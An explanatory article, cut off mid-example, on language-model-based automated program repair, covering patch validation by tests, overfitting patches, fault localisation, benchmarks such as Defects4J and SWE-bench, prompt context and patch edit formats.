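# Language models for automated program repair: generating patches, testing them, and where they fail

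## What program repair is and how candidate patches are tested

Automated program repair uses software instead of a programmer to produce bug fixes. A bug is a fault in code that makes a program behave differently from what its users intend, and a patch is a code change meant to remove the bug. Most current repair tools use a large language model to write patches. This is a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. The literature has grown quickly. The updated version of *A Systematic Literature Review on Large Language Models for Automated Program Repair* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) covers 189 papers from 2020 to September 2025.

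Zhang and colleagues formally define program repair as finding a minimal change to a program P that makes it satisfy a specification S, which P initially does not satisfy. Few programs have a complete specification, but many have tests. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected one. A collection of tests, called a test suite, usually stands in for S, and it must include at least one test that the buggy program fails.

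An oracle is whatever decides whether a patched program behaves as it should. A test suite is the most common oracle in repair research. Others include a known attack that must stop working, a formal specification, and a human reviewer. Relying on tests assumes that the suite is good enough to describe the program thoroughly, as Xuan, Martinez and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Nopol*. They consider this assumption reasonable for projects with strict development practices, such as the Apache libraries, where most commits come with a test for the change.

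### A bug in a binary search

A binary search finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle element and discarding the half that cannot contain the value. The Python version below has a bug in its loop condition.

```python
def find(a, x):
    lo = 0
    hi = len(a) - 1
    while lo < hi:            # should read: while lo <= hi
        mid = (lo + hi) // 2
        if a[mid] == x:
            return mid
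        if a[mid] < x:
            lo = mid + 1
        else:
            hi = mid - 1
    return -1
```

The variables `lo` and `hi` mark the first and last positions left to search. When only one position remains, `lo` equals `hi`, and the faulty condition ends the loop before the program checks that position.

Suppose the test suite has three tests, all on the list [3, 5, 8]. A search for 5 should return position 1, a search for 4 should return -1 (not found), and a search for 8 should return position 2. The buggy program passes the tests for 5 and 4. In the search for 8, it checks the middle element, 5, and moves `lo` to 2. `lo` and `hi` are now both 2, so the loop stops and the program returns -1, which fails the test.

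### The generate-and-validate loop

In generate-and-validate repair, a tool proposes many candidate patches and keeps those that pass a check. It first works out which lines or functions cause the failure, a step called fault localisation. It then generates a candidate for a suspicious place in the code, compiles the changed program, and runs the tests. If the candidate fails, the tool discards it and tries another, until one passes or it runs out of time.

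Assume that localisation has picked out the loop condition and the line that sets `hi`. Here are four candidates and what happens to each.

| Candidate patch | Search for 5 | Search for 4 | Search for 8 | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `while lo =< hi:` | not run | not run | not run | discarded, does not compile |
| `while lo != hi:` | pass | pass | fail | discarded, fails a test |
| `hi = len(a)` | pass | pass | pass | kept, but wrong |
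| `while lo <= hi:` | pass | pass | pass | kept, and correct |

Python has no operator `=<`, so the candidate that contains it never runs, and rejecting it takes almost no computation. This step catches more mistakes in some languages than in others. A Java compiler also rejects undeclared variables and mismatched types, while Python reports those mistakes only when the line executes, so they show up as test failures. The `!=` candidate runs, but in the search for 8 it stops the loop at the same point as the original condition.

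The candidate `hi = len(a)` is more troublesome. It sets `hi` one place past the end of the list, which makes `lo < hi` the right loop condition, but the later line `hi = mid - 1` excludes one position too many. A search for 3 checks 5, sets `hi` to 0, stops, and returns -1, although 3 is at position 0. No test in the suite searches for 3.

Repair researchers call a patch plausible if it compiles and passes every available test, and correct if it does what the program's users intend. An overfitting patch is plausible but not correct. Of the two plausible patches in the table, only `while lo <= hi` is correct. Plausible patches are wrong often enough that the distinction matters for every result in the field.

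Patches with different wording can be equally correct. The condition `lo < hi + 1` would work just as well because the variables are whole numbers. The change to `hi = len(a)` would also work if the tool changed `hi = mid - 1` to `hi = mid` as well. Researchers therefore often judge a patch by whether it behaves like the developer's fix rather than whether its text matches.

Published studies differ on what counts as a correct patch. Renzullo, Reiter and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Program Repair*, found one tool whose developers required a correct patch to pass the tests and be equivalent to the original fix, and another whose developers accepted any patch that passed the tests. They also found that many tools stop at the first solution, while others continue until a fixed time budget runs out. In the example, a tool that tried the candidates in the table's order and stopped at the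 first one that passed the tests would deliver the wrong patch.

Some tests are flaky, meaning they pass or fail intermittently on the same code, so one chance failure can make a tool discard a correct patch. When Silva, Saavedra and Monperrus (2024), in *GitBug-Java*, assembled a collection of Java bugs, they ran each candidate bug-fix five times without internet access and kept only those with identical results. This excluded 100 bug-fixes because their tests were flaky or they failed to run offline. Testing patches is also a security risk, because the tool executes code that nobody has read. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, built a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a generated program cannot reach the host machine or the network.

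### Where candidates came from before language models

The loop is older than language models, and the step that generates candidates has changed the most. Three earlier methods show what that step has to achieve.

*Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) presented GenProg, which searches for patches using a method modelled on biological evolution. GenProg keeps a population of program variants, which it changes by inserting, deleting or swapping statements and by combining parts of different variants. It scores each variant by a weighted sum of the tests it passes, and variants with higher scores are more likely to be used to produce the next generation. When a variant passes every test, GenProg removes the unneeded changes. It repaired ten C programs totalling 63,000 lines in under 200 seconds on average.

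GenProg keeps this search manageable with two restrictions. It concentrates on statements that the failing test executes and the passing tests do not, and it builds patches using only statements copied from elsewhere in the same program. The second restriction assumes that a program missing a check in one place probably performs it in another.

Both restrictions make the binary search harder to repair. The only line that the search for 8 executes and the other two tests do not is `lo = mid + 1`, which is correct. GenProg could not write `lo <= hi` unless a loop with that condition already existed somewhere. It could copy the statements that compute and check `mid` and insert them after `lo = mid + 1`, but that variant still cannot find 3, even though it passes all three tests.

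Fix templates instead supply the change in advance. *TBar* (Liu, Koyuncu and colleagues, 2019) collects 35 templates in 15 categories from earlier work and presents a tool that tries them systematically. One template inserts a check that a value is not null before a statement uses it. Another replaces an operator with a different one of the same class. If that class holds the six comparison operators, applying the operator template to the loop condition gives five candidates, and only `<=` passes the three tests.

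On Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, the template-based tool TBar correctly fixed 74 bugs when Liu and colleagues gave it the exact location of the fault, and 43 when it relied on ordinary fault localisation. Template-based tools can make only the changes their templates describe. Many templates also need an ingredient, such as a variable or expression to insert, and Liu and colleagues found that a bad choice may produce a plausible but incorrect patch.

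Constraint solving works backwards from the tests to the conditions a patch must satisfy. *SemFix* (Nguyen, Qi and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with a fragment of an aircraft collision-avoidance program where one line assigns the wrong value to the variable `bias`. SemFix replaces the right-hand side of that line with an unknown function f of the three available inputs. For each test that reaches the line, it runs the program up to that point with real values, then treats the result of f as a symbol and works out what conditions the symbol must satisfy for the test to pass. Three tests reach the line, all with 1 as the first input. For these tests to pass, f must return more than 110 when the other two inputs are 11 and 110, at most 100 when they are 0 and 100, and more than 60 when they are −20 and 60.

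No constant satisfies all three, since it would have to be above 110 and at most 100. SemFix then allows one addition and finds the correct fix, f = `up_sep` + 100, where `up_sep` is the second input.

The same reasoning works for the loop condition of the binary search, written as f(lo, hi). The search for 5 passes only if f(0, 2) is true, and the search for 8 also requires f(2, 2) to be true. The search for 4 has to end, so f must be false at (0, 0) or at (1, 0). The condition `lo <= hi` meets these requirements, but so does `hi > 0`, which makes a search for 9 loop forever. A solver could return either condition, because it guarantees only that its answer fits the tests.

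Xuan and colleagues used constraint solving to repair faulty or missing conditions in Java. Their tool forces a condition to be true or false during a failing test and checks whether the test now passes. If it does, the tool uses a solver to find an expression that yields that value. It fixed 17 of 22 real bugs, four of them only after the researchers had added test cases by hand.

### Why a language model can propose fixes

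GenProg can only make repairs from code already in the program, templates cover only the repairs an expert foresaw, and solvers are practical only for fairly small expressions. A language model can draw on code from millions of other programs, which helps because much of the code programmers write is repetitive.

*On the Naturalness of Software* made this point with n-gram models, which are very simple models that predict each token (a unit of text such as a word, a variable name or an operator) from the few tokens before it. The researchers trained the models on 90% of a body of text and tested them on the other 10%. They measured the average surprise per token in bits, which is higher when a model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens that actually appear. For English, the figure levelled off a little below 8 bits. For Java projects it was much lower, in some cases under 2 bits. Eight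 bits correspond to choosing among 256 equally likely tokens, and two bits to choosing among four.

Java's stricter grammar does not fully explain why its code is more predictable than English. The researchers trained a model on one Java project and tested it on nine others. If grammar were the whole explanation, the model should have done equally well on every project. Each project was more predictable from its own code than from the code of the others, so the models had also learned habits of naming and phrasing.

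*On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues, 2015) examined 8,296 bug-fixing commits in ten Java projects. Lines with bugs were less predictable to a language model than other lines, and the fixes that replaced them were significantly more predictable. This is only a tendency, and many unusual lines are correct. The model directed programmers to bugs about as efficiently as two existing bug-finding tools, which also raise many false alarms. Still, if fixes tend to be more predictable than the code they replace, a model that writes predictable code has a reasonable chance of writing fixes.

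The surprise has an exact definition. A language model gives a sequence of tokens t₁, t₂, …, t_N the probability

P(t₁ … t_N) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(t_N | t₁ … t_{N−1}),

where each factor is the probability of a token given everything before it. The negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of this product, or equivalently the sum of −log P over the tokens. Low values mean that the text is familiar to the model. Dividing by N gives an average per token, which allows a comparison between texts of different lengths.

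Suppose a model is given the binary search up to `while`, and it assigns `lo` a probability of 0.9, then `<=` 0.6 and `<` 0.3, and then `hi` 0.95 in either case. (These numbers are invented.) The condition `lo <= hi` has probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.51 and, with natural logarithms, a negative log-likelihood of 0.67. The condition `lo < hi` has probability 0.26 and a negative log-likelihood of 1.36. The correct condition, `lo <= hi`, is only about twice as probable because both are common in published binary searches, and which one is right depends on how the program sets `hi`.

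### Sampling many candidates, and pass@k

The tool writes a patch by sampling from the model. It draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and draws the next. Repeating this gives different candidate patches. Raising a setting called temperature makes the candidates more varied, because less likely tokens are drawn more often.

Chen and colleagues showed how much repeated sampling can achieve when tests are available to sort the results. Their models are now old, and the task was writing short Python functions from descriptions, not repair. One model solved 37.7% of 164 problems with a single sample per problem. When the researchers drew 100 samples per problem and submitted the one with the highest average log-probability, it solved 44.5%. When they used the tests to pick from the 100, it solved 77.5%, so the samples often included a working function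 that log-probability failed to identify.

The standard measure here is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples passes the tests. Drawing exactly k samples per problem gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c samples that pass, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible choices of k samples that contain no passing sample. The benchmark score is the average of pass@k over all problems.

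If a model had sampled the four candidates for the binary search, n would be 4 and c would be 2, since two of them pass. For k = 2, there are C(4, 2) = 6 possible pairs, and C(2, 2) = 1 of them has no passing patch, so pass@2 = 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. Chen and colleagues prove that calculating pass@k directly from the pass rate, which is 0.5 here, gives a biased estimate. For this example, that estimate would be 1 − (1 − 0.5)² = 0.75.

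In this formula, c counts samples that pass the tests. If c counted only the correct patch, it would be 1, and the result would be 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. A pass@k figure for repair therefore depends on what the researchers counted as a pass.

*A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sorts 63 repair systems into four families. Systems in the first family fine-tune a model (train it further on bug fixes), and those in the second only prompt it. Both generate patches in a single round. The third family consists of procedural pipelines, which follow a fixed script through several rounds. In the fourth, the model is an agent that chooses its own next step and calls tools such as a test runner.

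### The benchmarks

Researchers compare repair systems on shared collections of bugs. Four of them account for much of the evidence in this field.

Defects4J is the oldest of these benchmarks and the standard one for Java repair. Just, Jalali and Ernst (2014) released it with 357 real bugs from five Java projects, and version 3.0.1 of its repository has 854. Most of the bugs are more than ten years old, so their fixes may well be in a language model's training data.

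*QuixBugs* (Lin, Koppel and colleagues, 2017) is much smaller and simpler. It contains 40 short programs in both Java and Python, each with a bug on a single line, like the binary search above.

GitBug-Java is an attempt to avoid bugs that were in language models' training data. Silva and colleagues accepted only commits from January to October 2023. They counted a commit as a bug fix if at least one test failed before it and none failed after it. From 51,276 commits, they collected 199 bugs in 55 projects. The median fix touches one file and two hunks (contiguous blocks of changed lines). The bugs are less varied than the number of projects suggests, because two projects, a vehicle-tracking application and an HTML library, supply 110 of them.

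*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a programmer's ordinary work. It contains 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. The model receives the text of an issue, which may be a bug report or a feature request, and the whole codebase, which averages 438,000 lines. It must find where to make the change by itself. The developers' solutions change 32.8 lines on average. In each task, at least one test must go from failing to passing, and a median of 51 further tests check that the patch has not broken anything else. SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 tasks that are more self-contained and focus on bug fixes.

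## Finding the fault and choosing what the model is shown

A project may contain hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Before a model can write a patch, a person or tool must choose which part to change and what else to show the model. Both choices greatly affect how many bugs a system repairs.

### Ranking lines by suspicion

Spectrum-based fault localisation starts from a record of which lines each test executes. A line is suspicious if failing tests execute it and passing tests mostly do not. Hossain, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Dive into Large Language Models for Automated Bug Localization*, give Ochiai as an example of the tools that repair systems use for this step. Its score for a line is

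score = e_f / √((e_f + n_f)(e_f + e_p)),

where e_f is the number of failing tests that execute the line, n_f the number of failing tests that do not, and e_p the number of passing tests that execute it. The score is 1 when every failing test executes the line and no passing test does. It is 0 when no failing test executes it.

In the binary search from the previous section, the test that searches for 8 fails, and the tests that search for 5 and 4 pass. All three execute the faulty loop condition, so e_f = 1, n_f = 0 and e_p = 2, and its score is 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. Only the failing test executes `lo = mid + 1`, so this correct line scores 1/√1 = 1 and ranks first. Two more correct lines score 0.71, and the loop condition ties for fourth place with four other lines. Adding tests would not separate the loop condition from `lo = 0`, because every call to the function executes both.

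In *The Fact Selection Problem in LLM-Based Program Repair*, Parasaram, Yan and colleagues (2024) calculated Ochiai rankings for BugsInPy, a set of 501 bugs from 17 real Python projects. On average, the faulty line ranked 2,502nd in the codebase and the faulty function ranked 22nd. A tool might reasonably try 22 functions, but generating and testing patches for 2,500 lines would take a lot of computation. This is one reason many recent studies give the model a whole function and let it find the faulty lines.

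Hossain and colleagues trained a model to mark the first and last faulty tokens within a function. In one of their examples, the fix replaces the method name `getProperty` with `get` in the middle of a long line. A second model writes only the replacement, so it can't introduce mistakes into the rest of the line. The first model marked the tokens much more accurately when the researchers told it which line was faulty.

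### Perfect localisation and what it does to scores

In many experiments, researchers skip the search for the fault and tell the system where the developer made the fix, a setup called perfect localisation. Some studies reveal the exact lines and others only the function, while SWE-bench reveals neither. As Hossain and colleagues point out, revealing the location allows a fairer comparison of how well systems write fixes, but it is unrealistic because someone with a new bug has no developer's fix to consult.

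Scores from these settings measure performance on different tasks. In the binary search, a model that may edit only the loop condition cannot propose the overfitting patch `hi = len(a)`, so giving the exact location rules out some bad patches as well as saving search time. The bugs may differ too. Parasaram and colleagues told the model which function to fix, so they kept only bugs whose fix stays within one function. They also excluded bugs they could not reproduce, which left 314 of the 501. A success rate on those bugs is not comparable with one from a benchmark that includes fixes across several files.

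The template-based tool TBar produced many fewer correct fixes when it was not given the bug's exact location. In August 2026, Liu, Bigdeli and colleagues measured the same effect for language models in *Rethinking Automated Program Repair*. They collected C++ programs from AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site, and paired each incorrect submission with a correct one by the same participant. They kept 640 bugs with small fixes.

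The researchers tested two repair methods with the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, for up to ten rounds per bug. CodeCorrector analyses the program to infer the direction of a repair before writing the patch. ChatRepair revises its patches using feedback from earlier attempts. Both received the problem description, the error message and up to three failed tests. The table gives the number of bugs for which each method found a patch that passed all the collected tests.

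| Location revealed | CodeCorrector | ChatRepair |
|---|---|---|
| Exact lines | 295 (46%) | 292 (46%) |
| Hunk, with nearby unchanged lines | 179 (28%) | 237 (37%) |
| Nothing | 112 (18%) | 205 (32%) |

ChatRepair and CodeCorrector look equally good when given the exact faulty lines, but ChatRepair repairs almost twice as many bugs when neither is given a location. A comparison that used only perfect localisation would miss this difference. CodeCorrector also rewrote much more of the program without a location. Lines preserved from the original made up 85% of its repaired programs with exact lines and 54% with no location, compared with 92% and 85% for ChatRepair.

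Liu and colleagues found that, overall, withholding the fault's location instead of giving the exact lines multiplied the odds of repair by 0.40 (the odds ratio). Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a 50% chance of repair would fall to about 29%.

They also conclude that complex bugs depend less on precise localisation, but the evidence is mixed. One measure of complexity was how many of four kinds of edit (insertions, deletions, relabellings and moves) the fix makes to the program's syntax tree. For fixes with one kind of edit, the odds ratio without a location was 0.34. For fixes with all four, it was 0.56, and the loss was not statistically significant, but there were only 83 such bugs. A second measure, based on the number of hunks and lines, shows no clear trend. Removing the location hurt repair as much for bugs that needed single-line changes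 in several hunks as for those that needed a single changed line.

Localisation also affected cost. ChatRepair repaired 71 bugs per dollar when given the exact faulty lines, 24 when given the hunk and 48 when given no location. The study also tried more expensive models on 211 bugs of intermediate difficulty, with the exact lines revealed. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, repaired 175 of them at about 3 repairs per dollar, while DeepSeek-V3.2 repaired 75 at about 76 per dollar. Turning on high-effort reasoning for the remaining bugs added 64 repairs for DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 3 for GPT-5. Liu and colleagues suggest running a cheap model first and sending only the bugs it fails to repair to an expensive one.

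### Code around the fault

Once a system has located the fault, it has to choose what else to put in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. The simplest addition is the code just above and below the fault. This code indicates what the program is for and often contains fix ingredients, the identifiers or expressions that the correct patch needs. A model is unlikely to guess a project's own variable names, especially rare ones, without seeing them.

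Prenner and Robbes (2023) measured the effect of this local context in *Out of Context*. They fine-tuned a separate copy of CodeT5, a small model with 60 million parameters, for each amount of context. They marked the faulty lines in the input, had each model propose five fixes, and counted a success if one matched the developer's fix exactly. On MegaDiff, a large collection of Java fixes, the success rate rose from 20.4% with two lines of context to 26.3% with 56. On a collection of simple Python bugs, it rose from 53% to 62%. Lines before the fault were more useful than lines after it, and the best split put roughly 50–60% of the context before the fault.

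Extra context raised the success rate by more than 25 percentage points when the fix was to call a method on a different object, but it hardly helped when the fix was to change an operator, a number or a true/false value. This fits the idea that context mainly supplies names, because choosing `<=` instead of `<` requires no name from elsewhere in the file.

The results for individual bugs were surprisingly unstable. Of the bugs the model fixed with at least one amount of context, about 35% followed no clear pattern. The model might fix a bug with 18 lines on each side, fail with 20 and succeed again with 21. Some of this may come from the experiment itself, since each amount of context had a separately trained model.

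### Tests, error messages and issue text

Parasaram and colleagues tested a wider range of information by always giving the model the faulty function and adding different combinations of seven "facts", which produced more than 19,000 prompts for the 314 bugs. They asked for 15 responses to each prompt and counted the patches that passed the tests.

The table shows the average gain from each fact on half of the bugs. The gain is the relative increase in pass@1 (the chance that a single response passes) when prompts include the fact. A gain of 48% would raise a success rate of 20% to about 30%.

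| Fact | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Error message and stack trace | +48% | +41% |
| GitHub issue text | +44% | +20% |
| Values the variables should have had | +8% | +36% |
| Code of the failing test | +6% | +17% |
| Values the variables actually had | +3% | +8% |
| Declaration of the surrounding class | −3% | +3% |
| Signatures of the methods the function uses | −12% | +1% |

A stack trace lists the function calls in progress when the program failed, so it shows where the failure appeared and how execution got there. The issue text can explain what users wanted, which may not be clear from the code alone. For the third row, Parasaram and colleagues took the correct variable values from the fixed program, which a tool working on a new bug would not have.

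A fact that lowers a model's average can still help it fix particular bugs. Adding the class declaration slightly lowered GPT-3.5's average, but the model fixed four bugs only when the prompt included it. The best combination of facts also varied between projects, so Parasaram and colleagues trained a statistical model, Maniple, to choose the facts for each bug. With Maniple's choices, GPT-3.5 produced plausible patches for 88 of the other 157 bugs, compared with 66 when the prompts always added only the error information. The difference was smaller after people checked the patches, with 37 correct fixes against 31.

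### Related files and project history

Some fixes depend on code or decisions far from the faulty function. In *Hierarchical Knowledge Injection for Improving LLM-based Program Repair*, Ehsani, Parra and colleagues (2025) tested this on the same 314 Python bugs, again telling the model which function was faulty. They added information in three layers. The first contained most of the facts from the earlier study. The second added files that developers often changed together with the faulty one, the definitions of related functions and classes, and the latest commit to the faulty function. The third added extracts from the project's documentation and resolved issues.

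With Llama 3.3, the number of repaired bugs rose from 207 (65%) to 235 (74%) and then 250 (79%). The second layer helped with a bug in luigi, a Python workflow tool, where the fix was to switch off the recording of task history. The model used a nonexistent variable, `self._config`, when the prompt lacked the definition of the scheduler class, but it used the correct setting, `record_task_history`, once the definition was included.

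The second layer helped with nearly every type of bug. The third layer added ten repairs of general logic errors, three of interface bugs and none of performance bugs.

These totals probably overstate the value of the extra information. Ehsani and colleagues tried each new layer only on bugs that were still unrepaired, and sampled ten more responses for each bug. Ten more attempts with the old prompt might also have repaired some of them, and the study does not separate the two effects. Pass@1 rose much less than the totals, from 0.47 to 0.50 with the second layer, and stayed at 0.50 with the third. The study also tested each layer as a whole, so it gives no separate figure for project history.

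### What a bug report contributes

In the studies above, the researchers assembled the prompt. An agent can search the repository and run code itself, so it may need less from the person who reports the bug. Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, examined which parts of a report still matter. They used the 441 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked SWE-bench tasks. They labelled the contents of each report by hand and ran a simple agent on it three times with each of three models.

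Reports that included a suggested fix had much higher odds of success. The odds ratio was 3.97 for fixes written as code and 3.16 for fixes described in words, after adjusting for report length, task difficulty and the size of the developer's patch. An odds ratio of 3.97 would raise a 50% chance of success to about 80%, but this estimate is imprecise because only 38 reports included suggested code (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 13.01). Longer reports did worse. Those that gave the fault's location did better, with odds ratios of about 2 to 3, but none of the location results was statistically significant.

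Bruno and colleagues then took 65 reports that contained every main type of information and removed parts of them. This is stronger evidence, because the bug stays the same while the report changes. Removing the suggested fix gave an odds ratio of 0.65, and removing both the fix and the location gave 0.42. Removing the location alone made no significant difference. The agents performed well without the steps to reproduce the bug and the description of the expected behaviour, both of which developers usually value highly.

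Of the 114 suggested fixes the researchers compared with the developers' patches, 68 described the complete solution. Removing a complete suggestion reduced success by 11%, while removing a partial one had no effect. Some successes on this benchmark therefore come from tasks in which the report already contains the answer, and these are weaker evidence of the agent's ability to work out a repair.

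### Why more information can lower success

A model can overlook useful information in a long prompt, as a bug in the data analysis library pandas shows. A function that reads JSON files did not set a default text encoding, and the developer fixed it by using UTF-8 when the user had not chosen one. Parasaram and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for 15 patches under each of several conditions. With only the function, none passed the tests. With every type of information they had assembled, four passed and two of those were correct. With just the function, its runtime values and the issue text, 12 passed and 11 were correct. The issue text contained the essential detail, and the researchers think the other material distracted the model from it.

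Giving the model more facts helped only up to a point. When the best set of each size was chosen separately for each bug, success peaked at three facts with GPT-3.5 and four with Llama 3. This comparison slightly favours medium-sized sets, because seven facts can form 35 different sets of three and 35 of four, but only one of seven. Average success over all sets of a given size doesn't have this bias, and it also fell for the largest sets.

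In practice, including all the facts led to only modestly fewer repairs. On the second half of the bugs, GPT-3.5 repaired 72 with all the facts and 77 with the combination that had worked best on the first half. The best combination in hindsight repaired 84. The models tested are also old, and newer ones may handle long prompts better.

Extra context can also lead the model to a specific wrong fix. In one of Prenner's examples, the correct fix was to add a call to `finish()`. The model found it with one line of context on each side. With more context, the input included a log message that mentioned `PApplet.onDestroy()`, and the model inserted calls based on that name instead.

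Ehsani, Manotas and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of distraction in *How Do LLMs Read Bug Reports?*, using 319 Python and Java bugs. They gave three models the faulty function and the bug report, then deleted parts of the report and measured how much the patch changed. They call this influence "attention", though they did not measure it inside the model.

The bug description had more influence in successful repairs than in failed ones. Version information, such as a library's release number, had more influence in failed repairs, although this difference was not significant for one model. A closer analysis of Qwen3-32B found that repairs were more likely to succeed when several parts of the bug report affected the patch (odds ratio 2.07) and less likely when a single part dominated (0.40). In one failure, the model focused on a sentence about an external pull request, which it could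 not open, and overlooked an earlier explanation of the error.

When a repair succeeded, the model also tended to have relied on the parts of the report that developers considered important. Four developers rated the sections of 100 reports, and the average rank correlation between their ratings and the model's "attention" was 0.60 for successful repairs and 0.34 for failed ones.

Ehsani and colleagues see misplaced attention as a key factor in failed repairs. Their results are consistent with that, but a model's failure to understand the bug could also explain them. Its patch may then be so unstable that it changes when the researchers delete almost anything, including a version number. Removing the version information and checking whether the model repairs more bugs would be a more direct test.

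How much the description matters may also depend on the type of system. Bruno and colleagues found that removing the summary or the observed behaviour from a report had no significant effect on their agents. Those agents could inspect the repository and run the program, while the models in the attention study had to write a patch from the function and the report alone.

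## How a language model generates candidate patches

After a system has located the fault and assembled the prompt, the model writes a corrected line, code to fill a gap, a complete function or a description of an edit, depending on the system. Each form requires different information and fails in different ways.

### Translating faulty code into fixed code

The first neural repair tools treated repair as translation, with buggy code as the source language and fixed code as the target. An encoder network converts the faulty code into lists of numbers, and a decoder network uses them to write the fixed code token by token. *Neural Program Repair with Execution-based Backpropagation* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2022) describes RewardRepair, a Java tool of this kind. It takes the faulty code, ten lines around it and a summary of the class, and generates up to 100 tokens of replacement code.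 Given the faulty line from the binary search, `while lo < hi:`, such a tool should produce `while lo <= hi:`.

A fix usually repeats most of the faulty line, so these models often copy their input unchanged. They also write a lot of code that does not compile. On average, 45.3% of RewardRepair's 30 most probable patches for each bug compiled, the highest rate among the four translation tools compared. On one benchmark, the most common compiler error was a name that the compiler could not find, which accounted for 606 of 1,883 failures.

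Translation models also need pairs of faulty and fixed code. Researchers usually collect these by searching project histories for commit messages with words such as "bug" or "fix". *Less Training, More Repairing Please* (Xia and Zhang, 2022) points out that such commits often contain unrelated changes. Keeping only small commits reduces this noise, but it may limit the kinds of fix a model can learn.

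### Filling a gap at the faulty line

Xia and Zhang removed the need for bug-fix pairs by turning repair into a fill-in-the-blank task. Their tool, AlphaRepair, uses CodeBERT, a 125-million-parameter model trained to restore hidden tokens in ordinary code. AlphaRepair replaces the faulty line with blanks and keeps the original line as a comment. CodeBERT then fills the blanks using the code on both sides.

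The tool tries several patterns that keep different parts of the line. For the loop condition, they would include these:

```
____ ____ ____ ____ ____      (whole line)
while lo ____ ____ ____       (end of the line)
while lo ____ hi:             (operator only)
```

The length of the fix is unknown, so AlphaRepair repeats most patterns with different numbers of blanks. The longest version has ten more tokens than the original line.

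On Defects4J 1.2, an older version of the benchmark with 391 bugs, Xia and Zhang's tool correctly fixed 20 bugs by replacing the whole faulty line with a blank for the model to fill. Keeping the start or end of the line added 28 fixes, templates for conditions and method calls added 21, and giving the model the faulty line as a comment added 5. The total of 74 assumes that the tool is told which line is faulty. With ordinary fault localisation it fixed 50, partly because it had to spread its candidates over as many as 40 suspicious lines.

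In one repair, the faulty condition compared a name with a list of HTML tags that omitted "script". AlphaRepair proposed "script", "head", "html" and "font". The surrounding code was enough to suggest an HTML tag, but the tool needed tests to identify the missing one.

AlphaRepair can change only one line. Newer infilling models determine the length of the missing code and can fill a gap of several lines. They still fail if the gap is in the wrong place, because they leave any faulty code outside it unchanged.

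### Rewriting the whole function

A model can also receive a faulty function and write a complete corrected version, so the system needs to know only which function is faulty. In *Practical Program Repair in the Era of Large Pre-trained Language Models*, Xia, Wei and Zhang (2022) did this with models not specially trained for repair. Their prompt contained an instruction, two example repairs and the function to fix. One example came from the same project as the faulty function, to show the model that project's coding style.

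Rewriting the whole function lets the model change any part of it, but this is slow. To fix one operator in a twelve-line binary search, the model would have to write all twelve lines. It could also change a line by mistake while copying it.

### Writing an edit

Many current systems save time by having the model write only the change. The standard notation is the unified diff, which marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign. The fix for the binary search looks like this:

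```diff
@@ -3,3 +3,3 @@
     hi = len(a) - 1
-    while lo < hi:
+    while lo <= hi:
         mid = (lo + hi) // 2
```

The header marks the edit as covering three lines, starting at line 3, in both the old and new files. The program that applies the edit may reject the whole patch if the line numbers are wrong or the supposedly unchanged lines do not match the file, even when the idea behind the fix is correct.

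Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how this notation affects a model's accuracy in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, to write edits in different formats. The table shows how often a single answer passed the tests, averaged over five code-editing benchmarks and on the one devoted to bug fixing.

| What the model writes | All five | Bug fixing |
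|---|---|---|
| Complete code | 57.1% | 65.8% |
| Unified diff, changed lines only | 14.1% | 12.4% |
| Unified diff with three lines of context | 33.2% | 39.6% |
| The same, located by its text instead of line numbers | 54.4% | 65.9% |
| Each changed function in full | 57.3% | 67.6% |

Line numbers caused most of the loss in accuracy. Printing them beside the input code helped, but accuracy stayed far below what the model achieved when it wrote out the complete code. Cheng and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to fragments that break up the code's structure, which would explain why rewriting whole functions worked so well. When they also let the model choose between writing an edit and writing the complete code, it was as accurate as with complete code alone and cut time and cost by over 30% on long programs.

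Search-and-replace is another way to avoid line numbers. The model quotes the code to be changed and then writes its replacement. The quoted text must occur exactly once, or the location of the edit is ambiguous. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale*, a 2025 paper on an industrial repair system, reports that the system uses this format because the unified diff was too rigid and unlike the ordinary code in a model's training data.

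*Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write an edit when they did not have to work out the fix. Models received the old and new versions of 1,000 real files and had only to write the difference. Claude 4 Sonnet's unified diffs applied successfully in 89% of cases, GPT-4o's in 58% and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's in 49%. Nearly all the diffs were well-formed, and the test ignored line numbers where it could, so most failures probably came from text that did not match the file. When models wrote search-and-replace edits instead, GPT-4o's share of exactly correct results rose from 41% to 73%, but the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 50% to 7%, so the best format depends on the model.

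Some edit formats still use line numbers. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model trained to give a file path, a line number, at least one line to delete and any lines to add. This format can describe changes in several files without repeating the unchanged code between them.

### Beam search and sampling

A decoding procedure turns the model's token probabilities into patches. The simplest procedure, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token.

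Suppose a translation model is repairing the loop condition. The probabilities below are invented, with `<` more likely than in the first section because the input now includes the faulty line.

- After `while`, `lo` has probability 0.9 and `hi` 0.08.
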